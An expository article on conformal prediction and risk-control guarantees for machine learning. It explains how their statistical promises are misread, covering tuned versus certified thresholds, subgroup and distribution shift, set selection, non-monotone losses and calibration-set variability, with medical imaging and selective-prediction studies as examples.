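# How statistical guarantees for machine learning systems are misapplied and create a false sense of security

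## What a risk-control guarantee promises, and the argument from promise to trust

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a guarantee to the output of a machine learning model. It leaves the model unchanged and adds a final step, which uses labelled examples held out of training to replace the model's single answer with a prediction set. This is a list of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing the idea in the late 1990s. Later methods of risk control extend it to other kinds of error, such as the share of a tumour that a scan-reading program misses. The guarantees don't depend on the model being accurate or on anyone understanding its inner workings, and they hold for a finite number of examples rather than only in the limit. That makes these methods attractive in medicine,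 where models are opaque and errors can cause serious harm.

The theorems behind these guarantees are sound. The trouble comes later, when someone carries a percentage over from the theorem to a particular output.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 small patches of stained microscope images of colon tissue. Each patch shows one of nine tissue types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer, and the target coverage was 90%. For one patch in their illustration, the prediction set contains normal colon mucosa, which is the correct answer, and cancer-associated stroma. The developer of such a classifier can truthfully tell a hospital that its prediction sets contain the right tissue type with probability at least 90%. A pathologist looking at this one patient's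 set wants to know whether there is a 90% chance that the right answer is one of the two.

That program is a research demonstration, but it is intended for clinical practice, where it would be trained and calibrated once and then run on patient after patient. Hospitals already use conformal components. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that COMPOSER, a sepsis model in use at two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health, has a conformal component that rejects unfamiliar cases and data-entry errors. Withholding a prediction is a more modest use of conformal methods than putting a percentage on a diagnosis.

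### How split conformal prediction sets its threshold

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which takes only a few lines of code. The developer holds back n labelled examples, the calibration set, and chooses a score, a number that is high when a candidate answer fits the model's prediction badly. A simple choice, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use in their opening example, is one minus the model's probability for the answer. An answer with a model probability of 0.95 then scores 0.05. The user also sets α, the error budget, which is the highest error rate the user will tolerate. The procedure has three steps:

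1. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples.
2. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new case, score every possible answer and keep each one that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the developer of the tissue program has 99 calibration patches and an error budget of 0.10. Then (n+1)(1−α) is 100 × 0.90 = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.83, the program keeps every tissue type with a model probability of at least 0.17. Suppose the model gives a new patch a probability of 0.55 for normal mucosa and 0.25 for cancer-associated stroma, with 0.20 spread thinly over the seven other types. The patch's set then contains only normal mucosa and cancer-associated stroma.

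This delivers 90% whatever the quality of the model. The new patch and the 99 calibration patches together give 100 scores for true answers. If the new patch differs from the others only in having come last, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so each rank has probability 1/100, leaving ties aside. The set contains the true answer exactly when its score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means it is among the 90 smallest of the 100. The chance of that is 90/100. With n calibration patches and a target of 1−α, the same count gives ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and, without ties, exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1).

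The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, such as patches picked at random from a single archive. The cases need not be independent, but they must all have the same distribution, and a new scanner or a different mix of patients may change that distribution.

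The n+1 in the formula counts the new case along with the old ones. Omitting the new case lowers coverage, the fraction of cases whose set contains the true answer. With ten calibration examples and α = 0.10, the rule selects the largest score, for coverage of 10/11, or about 91%. The plain 90% quantile is the ninth smallest score, for coverage of 9/11, or about 82%. With eight examples or fewer, no calibration score is high enough for the n+1 rule, so the procedure has to keep every possible answer. A paper on coronary artery disease, *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, describes its threshold as the plain quantile. That error would lower coverage by about nine percentage points with ten calibration examples, but only about a tenth of a point with a thousand.

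A worthless model can meet the guarantee too. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets become random samples of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the target. So the 90% figure is not evidence that a program is good at reading tissue. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how small the sets are.

### Guarantees about other kinds of loss

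Risk control extends coverage guarantees to errors other than omitting the true answer. It starts from a loss, a number that scores one output. The loss is often 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, but sometimes it takes values in between. The risk is the average loss over cases. A risk-control guarantee is a theorem that bounds the risk, given stated conditions on the data and the procedure. Coverage of at least 90% is the special case in which the loss is 1 when a prediction set omits the true answer and 0 otherwise, and the risk is at most 10%.

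Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the split procedure to graded losses. Their systems have an adjustable setting, λ, and a higher λ makes the output more cautious: a program that outlines polyps, for instance, marks more pixels. Write R̂(λ) for the average loss on the n calibration examples at setting λ, and B for an upper limit on the loss of any single case. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

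(n/(n+1))·R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over all n+1 cases if the new case has the largest possible loss. The true average is therefore at most α, whatever the new case's loss. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss is also at most α. The full proof needs one more step because λ depends on which cases fell into the calibration set, and that step requires that the loss never rise as λ rises. With 99 examples, B = 1 and α = 0.10, the rule allows a total calibration loss of up to 9. If each loss is 0 or 1, that means up to nine misses in 99, which again gives the 90th smallest score.

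The same paper tests the rule on pooled collections of gut polyp images, with the loss equal to the fraction of polyp pixels missed, 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured risk averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The theorem bounds the average risk, which was below the limit here. But with a mean so close to 0.10 and a standard deviation that large, many of the individual splits must have exceeded it.

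A user who calibrates only once may prefer a guarantee about the particular threshold λ that calibration produced. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) provides one. The user chooses a risk limit α and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the risk at the chosen threshold is at most α. The method computes an upper confidence bound for each λ, which the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. It then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that value and at every larger one.

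The stronger guarantee requires larger prediction sets. For the 99 patches, with α and δ both at 0.10, an exact binomial bound allows five misses where the conformal rule allows nine, so the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to the 94th. A cruder bound may rule out every threshold. The simplest one that Bates and colleagues present, for illustration only, requires a calibration risk below α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is negative for 99 examples.

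Both methods so far rely on a loss that moves in one direction as λ rises. Some useful losses do not, among them the share of a program's reported findings that are false. For these, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, recast the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. For each candidate λ on a grid, state the hypothesis that the risk there exceeds α.
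2. Compute a p-value from the calibration data, a number that would seldom be small if the hypothesis were true.
3. Reject hypotheses with a correction for the number of tests. The simplest, Bonferroni's, demands a p-value of at most δ divided by the number of candidates.

The procedure certifies the risk at every λ whose hypothesis it rejects. With probability at least 1−δ, all of these certifications are correct, so the user may pick whichever certified λ performs best on some other measure, even using the same data. Without the correction, a search over many candidates would turn up some that looked safe by luck. The procedure may also reject none of the hypotheses, in which case it returns no λ.

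Conformal risk control assumes that cases are exchangeable, while the proofs for the two high-probability methods make the slightly different assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution.

### The argument for trusting one output

The pathologist wants a conclusion about the set on the screen. Getting there from any of these theorems takes an argument with five premises:

1. The threshold is certified: a procedure with a proved guarantee chose it.
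2. The promise holds for the calibration set in use.
3. The average applies to the case, or the subset of cases, at hand.
4. Deployment resembles calibration.
5. The loss measures the harm that matters.

Therefore, this output carries low risk.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion is reasonable. But the theorem alone does not establish any of premises 2 to 5. Even the premise about certification depends on what the developer did, and a good result on a validation set does not establish it. MAPIE's *Risk Control*, the documentation of a software library that implements these methods, warns that such a result does not guarantee similar performance on future data.

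The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets as well as patients, but a hospital has only one calibration set. When Kladny and colleagues calibrated their tissue classifier on only ten examples, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, although average coverage across all the sets was above 90%. High-probability methods address this problem best, but they still leave a probability of up to δ that the hospital's calibration set was unlucky, and the hospital can't tell from the procedure's output whether it was.

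The step from the average to the individual patient is the most tempting of the five. A marginal guarantee is about an average over all cases, while a conditional guarantee holds within a named group or for a single input. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which the prediction sets always contain the truth for a group that makes up 90% of people and never for the other 10%, so marginal coverage is exactly 90%. No method can promise coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the data.

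*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) gives an older argument that does not involve groups. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and we use a valid 95% method. Sometimes the set will contain both answers and be certain to include the truth, and sometimes it will be empty and certain to miss it, so the probability that this particular set contains the truth is not 95% in either case. Before seeing any data, one could safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that the set will contain the truth, but after seeing the set one may want to withdraw the offer. Shafer and Vovk follow Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, in assigning the 95% to the procedure rather than to the region it yields on particular data. So the pathologist's 90% does not follow from the theorem, and the true probability for this patch may be higher or much lower.

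People who build these methods generally know this. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that marginal coverage does not imply subgroup coverage and that guarantees may not hold when the data shift. Researchers who apply the methods are less careful. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, on skin lesions, correctly describes the guarantee as marginal, but the next sentence offers an uncertainty bound "for each individual". *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* writes its formula as a probability conditional on the single new case, a stronger statement than the theorem proves. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* asks how much confidence a prediction warrants "for the individual patient" and presents the coverage guarantee as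 the answer. The same slip appears in methodological work. In a stylised example with brain scans, Bates and colleagues write that, because of their guarantee, a doctor "could safely exclude diagnoses outside the set".

The average could also mislead that doctor about particular groups of patients. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports predictions for Alzheimer's disease in which high coverage of the easy majority masks low coverage of high-risk patients. The group that matters may also be one the system creates, such as the patients on whom clinicians act, and Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* notes that errors can concentrate among them.

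The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that deployment data will resemble the calibration data, and the calibration data cannot confirm this for future patients. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five kidney disease models had a coverage target of 90%. Four met it on test data from the original source, but all five fell below 30% on patients from another source.

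Someone has to choose the loss, and the theorem holds even if they choose badly. The brain-scan example assigns a loss of 100 to a missed stroke and 0.1 to a missed "normal". The plain coverage loss counts the two equally, so a program could meet a 10% error limit even if every error were a missed stroke. Coverage loss also doesn't penalize prediction sets for including extra classes. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often also included unlikely ones, which could lead a clinician to pursue the wrong diagnosis.

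Not every user needs all five premises. A laboratory manager who is responsible for the total number of errors over thousands of patches does not need the premise about the individual case, because the average is what the manager cares about. Shafer and Vovk defend confidence statements on similar grounds, arguing that it is useful to know that 95% of one's predictions are correct, even without a probability for each.

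Not every method has these gaps. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman (2024) lists among the common misreadings both the belief that conformal prediction gives individualised uncertainty and the opposite belief that it can never offer more than a marginal guarantee. Some variants give guarantees that hold within each class or each named group. Others tolerate certain kinds of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the deployment population and the one behind the calibration set, but the user must specify in advance which shifts to guard against.

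## Certified thresholds and thresholds that were only tuned

The first premise is that a procedure with a proved guarantee chose the threshold. The finished system does not show whether this is true. One developer may run a certified procedure, while another loosens the threshold until the error rate on the calibration set is just under α and calls the system "risk-controlled". Both end up with a single threshold and a calibration error no higher than α. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) studies assistants that reuse a stored answer when a classifier is confident that it recognises the request. The paper notes that earlier work on such systems chose the threshold simply by sweeping over a validation set.

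Much of the evidence comes from systems that answer when they are confident and otherwise abstain or pass the case on. The risk is usually the error rate on the inputs they answer, and a looser threshold lets them answer more inputs.

### What a search does to the error rate

Suppose the error budget for accepted inputs is 10%, but a threshold's true error rate on them is 12%. A developer who fixes this threshold in advance and tests it on 200 accepted calibration cases has about a 22.7% chance of seeing 20 errors or fewer, which would appear to meet the budget. If the developer instead tries 20 such thresholds and their calibration results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.773²⁰, or 99.4%. The developer then keeps one that passed, and its calibration error is low mainly because of luck.

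Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so real candidates are not independent, and an ordinary search does less damage than it would if they were. The difference depends on the data, so a proof has to allow for the worst case.

Bonferroni's correction divides δ among the candidates, which makes each test much stricter when there are many. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos et al.) also describes fixed-sequence testing, which gives every candidate the full δ. The developer tests the thresholds in an order chosen without looking at the calibration data and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The order matters a great deal, though. If the first threshold is so strict that it accepts only ten calibration cases, even ten correct answers cannot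 establish an error rate below 10%, and the procedure stops without certifying any threshold.

Basu measured the gain on MASSIVE, a benchmark of voice-assistant requests. With α at 0.10, the system answered 73.8% of requests from storage using a Hoeffding bound corrected for every candidate, and 94.0% using fixed-sequence testing.

Basu's guarantee limits the share of all requests that are both answered from storage and wrong. This is weaker than limiting the error rate among the answers served from storage. The difference is small at an acceptance rate of 94% but grows as the rate falls. On a smaller benchmark, with 134 calibration cases, Basu's own bound certified an acceptance rate of 18.5% at the same α. If 10% of all requests were then answered from storage and wrong, 54% of the answers served from storage would be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold.

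Choosing among many rules also makes it harder for an outside auditor to disprove a vendor's claim. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) considers a vendor who says that some rule on a fixed menu accepts at least a fraction κ of inputs with an error rate of at most α. The auditor has to show that every rule on the menu fails. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if the claim is true, some particular rule meets it, and the auditor wrongly rejects the claim only if the test wrongly rejects that rule. But with a long menu, some bad rule will probably look good on the audit sample, and the auditor then cannot reject the claim. When each rule accepts up to K intervals of the score, the sample needed to refute a claim that is false by a margin γ grows like K(1−κ)/(κγ²), up to logarithmic factors. The vendor's flexibility therefore adds little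 to the sample the auditor needs when the vendor promises to accept nearly every input. In simulations with K = 4, the menu's effect on the required sample was 4.4 times smaller at κ = 0.9 than at κ = 0.5.

### The Zhou and Wang audit

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often tuned and certified thresholds go over budget. Their detectors give each input a score that is higher when an error is more likely, and the system accepts inputs that score at or below the threshold. Zhou and Wang compared four rules. Each tries every calibration score as a threshold and keeps the loosest one whose estimated error rate among accepted cases is at most α. The rules differ in the estimate:

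- The tuned rule, which Zhou and Wang call "naive", uses the raw calibration error rate.
- The Hoeffding rule adds a safety margin that depends on the number of accepted cases and assumes only that losses lie between 0 and 1.
- The Clopper–Pearson rule uses exact binomial probabilities to find the highest error rate still compatible with the errors observed.
- The betting rule, due to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, places imaginary wagers against each possible error rate and discards a rate once the winnings would be implausibly large if it were true.

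The last three are certified using a Bonferroni correction over all n candidates, with δ = 0.10, so at most 10% of runs should go over budget.

The synthetic tests used 200 calibration cases, 5,000 test cases and 100 repetitions per setting. Errors made up 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, and their scores averaged 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of the other cases.

| Errors in the data | α | Tuned: accepted | Tuned: runs over budget | Hoeffding: accepted | Clopper–Pearson: accepted |
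|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 85% | 49% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 98% | 9% | 0% | 55% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 99% | 0% | 76% | 99% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 40% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.10 | 59% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.20 | 83% | 59% | 0% | 48% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 17% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 27% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 45% | 54% | 0% | 4% |

At α = 0.05, the tuned rule exceeded the error budget in 49% to 73% of trials. A rate near half is unsurprising, because the rule loosens the threshold until the calibration error just reaches the budget. The true error therefore falls close to α, either above or below it, and the search pushes it upwards. The rule did well only where the budget hardly constrained it, such as when errors made up 10% of the data and the budget was 20%. The audit counts overruns without giving their size, so an error rate of 5.1% counts the same as one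 of 15%.

The certified rules never exceeded the error budget in 2,700 synthetic runs, but in 15 of the 27 combinations of rule and setting the average acceptance rate was zero, so no errors were possible. The cases where a certified rule accepted a good share of inputs are more informative. With 10% errors and α = 0.10, Clopper–Pearson accepted 55% of inputs and the betting rule accepted 49%, and neither exceeded the budget in 100 trials each.

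Zhou and Wang then tested the rules on real data, which they split at random into calibration and test halves 50 times. One task was to detect faulty machines from recordings of seven machine types, where the error was missing a fault. The other was to detect AI-generated images from seven generators, where the error was accepting a fake as real. The tuned rule went over budget in 20% to 68% of the machine-sound splits and 34% to 52% of the image splits, while the certified rules did so in at most 2%. On the machine sounds, however, the certified rules abstained almost everywhere at budgets of 20% or less. The detectors were weak there, scoring a faulty clip above a normal one only 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tuned rule accepted some clips, but the detectors' scores gave it little basis for doing so.

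### Why one bound needs 380 clean cases and another 73

The zeros in the Hoeffding column follow from a short calculation. With 200 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.10, Bonferroni's correction gives each test a failure probability of δ′ = 0.10/200 = 0.0005. In the best case, all k accepted calibration cases are free of errors, and we need to find how large k must be to certify an error rate of at most α = 0.10.

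For Clopper–Pearson, suppose the true error rate were 10% or more. The chance of k correct answers in a row would then be at most 0.9ᵏ. The bound certifies the threshold once this falls to δ′, which requires

k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1−α)) = 7.60/0.105 ≈ 72.1,

or 73 cases.

The Hoeffding bound is the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ′)/(2k)). With no errors, the margin alone has to be at most α, which requires

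k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / (2α²) = 7.60/0.02 ≈ 380.05.

Zhou and Wang give this as 380, though the strict minimum is 381. Both figures exceed the 200 calibration cases available, so the Hoeffding rule would reject even a perfect detector. At α = 0.05 the gap widens, to about 1,520 cases against 149.

Hoeffding's margin is wide because it must hold even for losses that vary as much as a coin flip. Errors that occur in a few percent of cases vary much less. Bates and colleagues compared four bounds on losses of 0 or 1 and found that the simple Hoeffding bound was never the tightest. So a developer whose certified procedure rejects every threshold should try a tighter bound before giving up on certification. Clopper–Pearson is the natural choice when each loss is 0 or 1. It does not apply to graded losses, such as the fraction of a polyp missed, but the betting bound does.

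Much of the required number of clean cases comes from searching over thresholds. If the developer had fixed a single threshold beforehand, δ′ would be 0.10 and Clopper–Pearson would require only 22 clean cases.

### When calibration leaves out whole groups

A certified threshold still depends on exchangeability, and Zhou and Wang tested what happens without it. They built six synthetic groups with different error rates and score distributions, then calibrated on three and tested on the other three. For comparison, they randomly split data from all six groups between the calibration and test sets.

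Clopper–Pearson and the betting rule went over budget in at most 1% of trials with random mixing, but in 9% to 30% with separate groups. The low end of that range, at α = 0.05, is about what δ allows. The overrun rates at larger budgets exceeded that level, with Clopper–Pearson reaching 27% at α = 0.10 (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). The rules and the data were the same in both arrangements, so the difference must come from the split.

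A few difficult groups caused most of the failures on real data. For the images, Zhou and Wang held out three generators at a time and used a threshold certified for α = 0.20. They identify VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the hardest generators. Clopper–Pearson never went over budget when the test set contained at most one of these, but it did in 21% of runs with two and in every run with all three. In the machine-sound data, the difficult group was valves, on which one detector did barely better than chance. At α = 0.40, 63% of runs with valves in the test set went over budget, and none of the others did. The pooled calibration set had averaged the difficult groups with easier ones.

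As a remedy, Zhou and Wang computed a certified threshold for each calibration group separately and deployed the strictest. In the synthetic test at α = 0.10, this cut Clopper–Pearson's overruns from 27% to 1%, but also cut the acceptance rate from 0.62 to 0.02. Each group has only 200 calibration cases and a third of the original δ, so by the calculation above it needs 83 clean cases, which the hardest group seldom has. The remedy also carries no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration set. The tuned rule, applied group by group in the same way, still went over budget in 20% to 23% of runs.

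### Choosing the smallest of several valid sets

A developer can also lose the guarantee even after calibrating every model correctly. Suppose several models each produce prediction sets with 90% coverage. Smaller sets are more useful, so for each new input the developer returns the smallest one.

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of how choosing the smallest set can eliminate coverage. For each input, one of K methods, picked at random, returns the empty set, and the others return every possible answer. With K = 10, each method has 90% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty, so its coverage is zero. Coverage can also fall substantially when the methods are independent. If five independent methods each return the empty set 10% of the time and every possible answer otherwise, the smallest set contains the truth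 only when all five return every answer, which happens 59% of the time. Choosing by size favours sets that leave out the truth as well as sets that are small because the model is good.

The simplest fix is to build each of the K sets with an error rate of at most α/K. The chance that any of them misses the true answer is then at most α, so the developer can pick any set without losing the guarantee. With ten methods and α = 0.1, each set needs 99% coverage, which may make the sets too large to be useful.

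Hegazy and colleagues offer a compromise in which the choice is partly random. Suppose there are ten methods and the rule may pick any one of them with probability at most 20%, however small its set. The rule then chooses at random among the five smallest sets. If each method misses with probability 5%, the selected set misses with probability at most 10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.10. So 95% sets are enough for 90% coverage, where free choice would need 99% sets. The bound holds however the methods depend on one another. However, the same input may get different sets on different runs, and the version that removes this randomness doubles the bound on misses.

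For split conformal prediction they have a repair that avoids the inflation, at the price of some labelled data:

1. Set aside part of the labelled data and use it to estimate how large each method's set would be for any given input. The selection rule relies only on these estimates.
2. Apply the rule to each remaining calibration case, and record how the score of the true answer ranks among the chosen method's calibration scores.
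3. Calibrate on these ranks as if they were ordinary scores, and use the resulting rank as the cut-off for whichever method the rule chooses on a new input.

The proof requires that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable and that the selection rule not use the calibration cases. In experiments on synthetic data and three standard regression datasets, this version came close to its 90% target and had the shortest intervals of the methods compared. An uncorrected method, which picked the model with the best average interval size on the calibration data, fell short of 90% on the synthetic data. It chose one model for all inputs, which is a milder form of selection than choosing a model for each input.

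*Localized conformal model selection* (2026) gives another way to use the shortest interval for each input. It takes the shortest interval at each of a range of error levels and returns the union of these intervals. It sets the range in advance so that enough calibration cases would be covered whichever models gave the shortest intervals. Its guarantee holds for finite samples, provided the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the models are fixed beforehand.

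### Losses that rise and fall with the threshold

If the loss can rise as the setting λ becomes more cautious, conformal risk control gives a threshold that is not certified, even though it looks certified.

The error rate among accepted inputs can rise when the threshold is made stricter. Suppose a system accepts ten cases and gets one wrong, for an error rate of 10%. A slightly stricter threshold might reject one of the correct answers, leaving one error in nine, or 11.1%.

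The original paper on conformal risk control, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, proved that with a loss of this kind the risk can come arbitrarily close to the largest possible loss. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, worked out when that happens. Their version of the counterexample has m unsafe settings, each of which independently incurs a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and one final setting that never incurs a loss. The formula selects the first setting that looks good enough on the calibration data. If an unsafe setting passes by luck with probability q, the expected loss is p(1 − (1−q)ᵐ). As in the search problem, trying more unsafe settings makes it more likely that one passes by luck. With 200 calibration cases, α = 0.10 and 20 unsafe settings at p = 0.12, the expected loss is about 11.7%, a modest breach of the 10% budget.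 A setting far above the budget rarely passes by luck, so large breaches need a tiny calibration set or an enormous number of settings. With 20 cases, p = 0.5 and 100,000 settings, the expected loss is about 43%.

The original paper already included one fix, which replaces each case's loss at a given λ with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This modified loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, so the guarantee holds again under exchangeability, but the outputs can become very cautious.

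Aldirawi and colleagues keep the loss as it is and lower the target from α to α − D, where, for a grid of m settings and losses between 0 and B,

D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n·ln(2m))).

For 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, D is 0.126 with 200 calibration cases, 0.056 with 1,000 and 0.018 with 10,000. The proof requires independent cases from one distribution, a finite grid and a final setting whose true risk is at most α − D. With 200 cases, no setting can meet that last condition for a budget α of 0.10, because α − D is negative and the risk cannot be.

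Aldirawi and colleagues tested the method on object detection in photographs, with α = 0.33, 200 settings and 2,500 calibration images. The formula gives D ≈ 0.037, so the last condition requires the final setting to have a risk of at most about 0.29. Its estimated risk was 0.32, so the condition probably fails, and they acknowledge that they have not established it. The method still did well in practice, with a mean test risk of about 0.31 and a risk above 0.33 in only 1% of splits. It returned an average of 8.7 detections per image, against 12.6 for the worst-case loss and 5.1 for uncorrected conformal risk control. The uncorrected method exceeded 0.33 in 48% of splits, but its mean risk was close to the target, and the guarantee of conformal risk control covers only the mean.

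Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead asks how much the result changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration data. If the effect on the average loss is at most β, running the procedure at α − β restores the guarantee. For systems that abstain, β is small when the model ranks its cases well, because removing one case then hardly moves the threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, β was 0.006 with 1,000 calibration images, about a tenth of the correction that Aldirawi and colleagues' formula gives for that many cases and 100 settings. For false findings in polyp images, it was 0.00007. But these values are estimated by resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves a proof that the estimate is reliable to future work, so a threshold set this way is not yet fully certified.

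For systems that abstain, the uncorrected procedure in Angelopoulos's ImageNet experiment is the rule Zhou and Wang call naive, which accepts as many cases as possible while keeping the calibration error within α. Angelopoulos found its accuracy "a hair below 90%", while Zhou and Wang found that its error exceeded α in about half of many trials. These results are compatible because, given a good model and a thousand calibration cases, a tuned threshold's error can be very close to α on average and still exceed it in about half of deployments.

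A user who needs the particular threshold to be safe can use Learn then Test, though it was the most cautious method in Angelopoulos's abstention and polyp experiments. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) provides a certificate that remains valid when the developer searches a finite grid of thresholds, and it does not require the loss to fall steadily. The certificate also puts a lower limit on the acceptance rate, so a system cannot qualify by refusing to answer.

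## One calibration set and the average over many

A developer can follow the conformal procedure exactly and still get a threshold that covers far fewer than 90% of cases. The 90% guarantee is an average over both the patients who might come next and the labelled examples that might have made up the calibration set. Chance differences between patients average out over the thousands a hospital sees. But the hospital calibrates only once and applies the same threshold to every later patient, so the error from an unlucky calibration set persists. The second premise, that the guarantee holds for the calibration set in use, therefore needs separate support.

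Suppose 1,000 hospitals each calibrate the same tissue classifier on their own ten patches, all drawn from the same population. Average coverage across the hospitals would be about 91%, as the theorem guarantees. But about 197 of the hospitals would have coverage below 85%, and about 107 would have coverage below 80%. If a hospital with 80% coverage processed 10,000 patches, it would miss the right tissue type about 2,000 times, when its staff expected at most 1,000 misses. A health ministry that pooled the errors from all the hospitals would see an error rate of about 9% and would not detect the problem.

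### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

These figures come from a formula whose only input from the data is the number of calibration examples. It holds when the calibration examples are independent draws from the population the system will be used on, and when scores are continuous, so that there are no ties. The realised coverage of a particular threshold is the fraction of all future cases that it covers.

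Now replace each calibration score with the fraction of the population that scores no higher. The n scores become n independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so its realised coverage is the k-th smallest of the n numbers. That coverage is below some level c exactly when at least k of the n numbers are below c:

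P(coverage < c) = Σ (n choose j) · cʲ · (1−c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

This is a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. Its mean is m = k/(n+1), which is the usual conformal guarantee, and its standard deviation is √(m(1−m)/(n+2)). The guarantee limits only the mean. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

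With ten examples and α = 0.10, k is 10, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten examples came from the easiest 85% of the population, which has a 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, chance of happening. The standard deviation of coverage is about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 examples it is about one point, and coverage below 85% is practically impossible.

A larger calibration set reduces the size of the shortfall when coverage falls below 90%, as with the tuned thresholds above, but it does not make a shortfall less likely. The chance of one rises from 35% with ten examples to 45% with 100 and 48% with 1,000.

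Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proves that the Beta distribution also describes long-run coverage when the whole sequence of calibration and future cases is exchangeable, even if the cases are not independent. For a finite batch of future cases, the number covered follows a related distribution, the beta-binomial, which accounts for random variation in both the batch and the calibration set. Misses within a batch are not independent, because all the cases share one threshold. Serving more patients therefore does not average out the effect of a bad calibration set. If scores can tie, the formula tends to understate realised coverage.

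Marques also gives the smallest calibration set that yields a finite threshold, (1−α)/α examples, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. These sets are much too small for stable coverage. Marques calculates that a developer needs 90 examples for a 90% chance that realised coverage is within five percentage points of a 90% target. Coming within one point takes 2,429 examples and within half a point takes 9,733, so halving the tolerance takes roughly four times the data.

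### The tissue experiment

The experiment by Kladny and colleagues shows the same spread on real images. It appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* in 2026. After training the colon-tissue classifier, they split the remaining patches into two parts. They divided one part into many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 patches and used the other to measure the coverage each set produced.

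Coverage fell below 85% in 19% of the ten-patch sets, very close to the 20% that the formula predicts. Kladny and colleagues report that shortfalls of this size disappear only at 200 patches. The formula gives 11% for sets of 50 and 1.5% for sets of 200. The close match is expected, since the theorem also covers medical images. The experiment is useful because it shows the calculation applying to a task that clinicians would recognise.

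Their larger complaint is that papers often advertise the conformal prediction guarantee as holding for calibration sets of any size. Kladny and colleagues argue that this suggests size does not matter, and that it may lead inexperienced clinicians to rely on sets that are too small and, at worst, to misdiagnose patients. They say the usual guarantee in effect assumes that the hospital recalibrates with fresh labelled data before each round of predictions, which they consider infeasible in a clinic.

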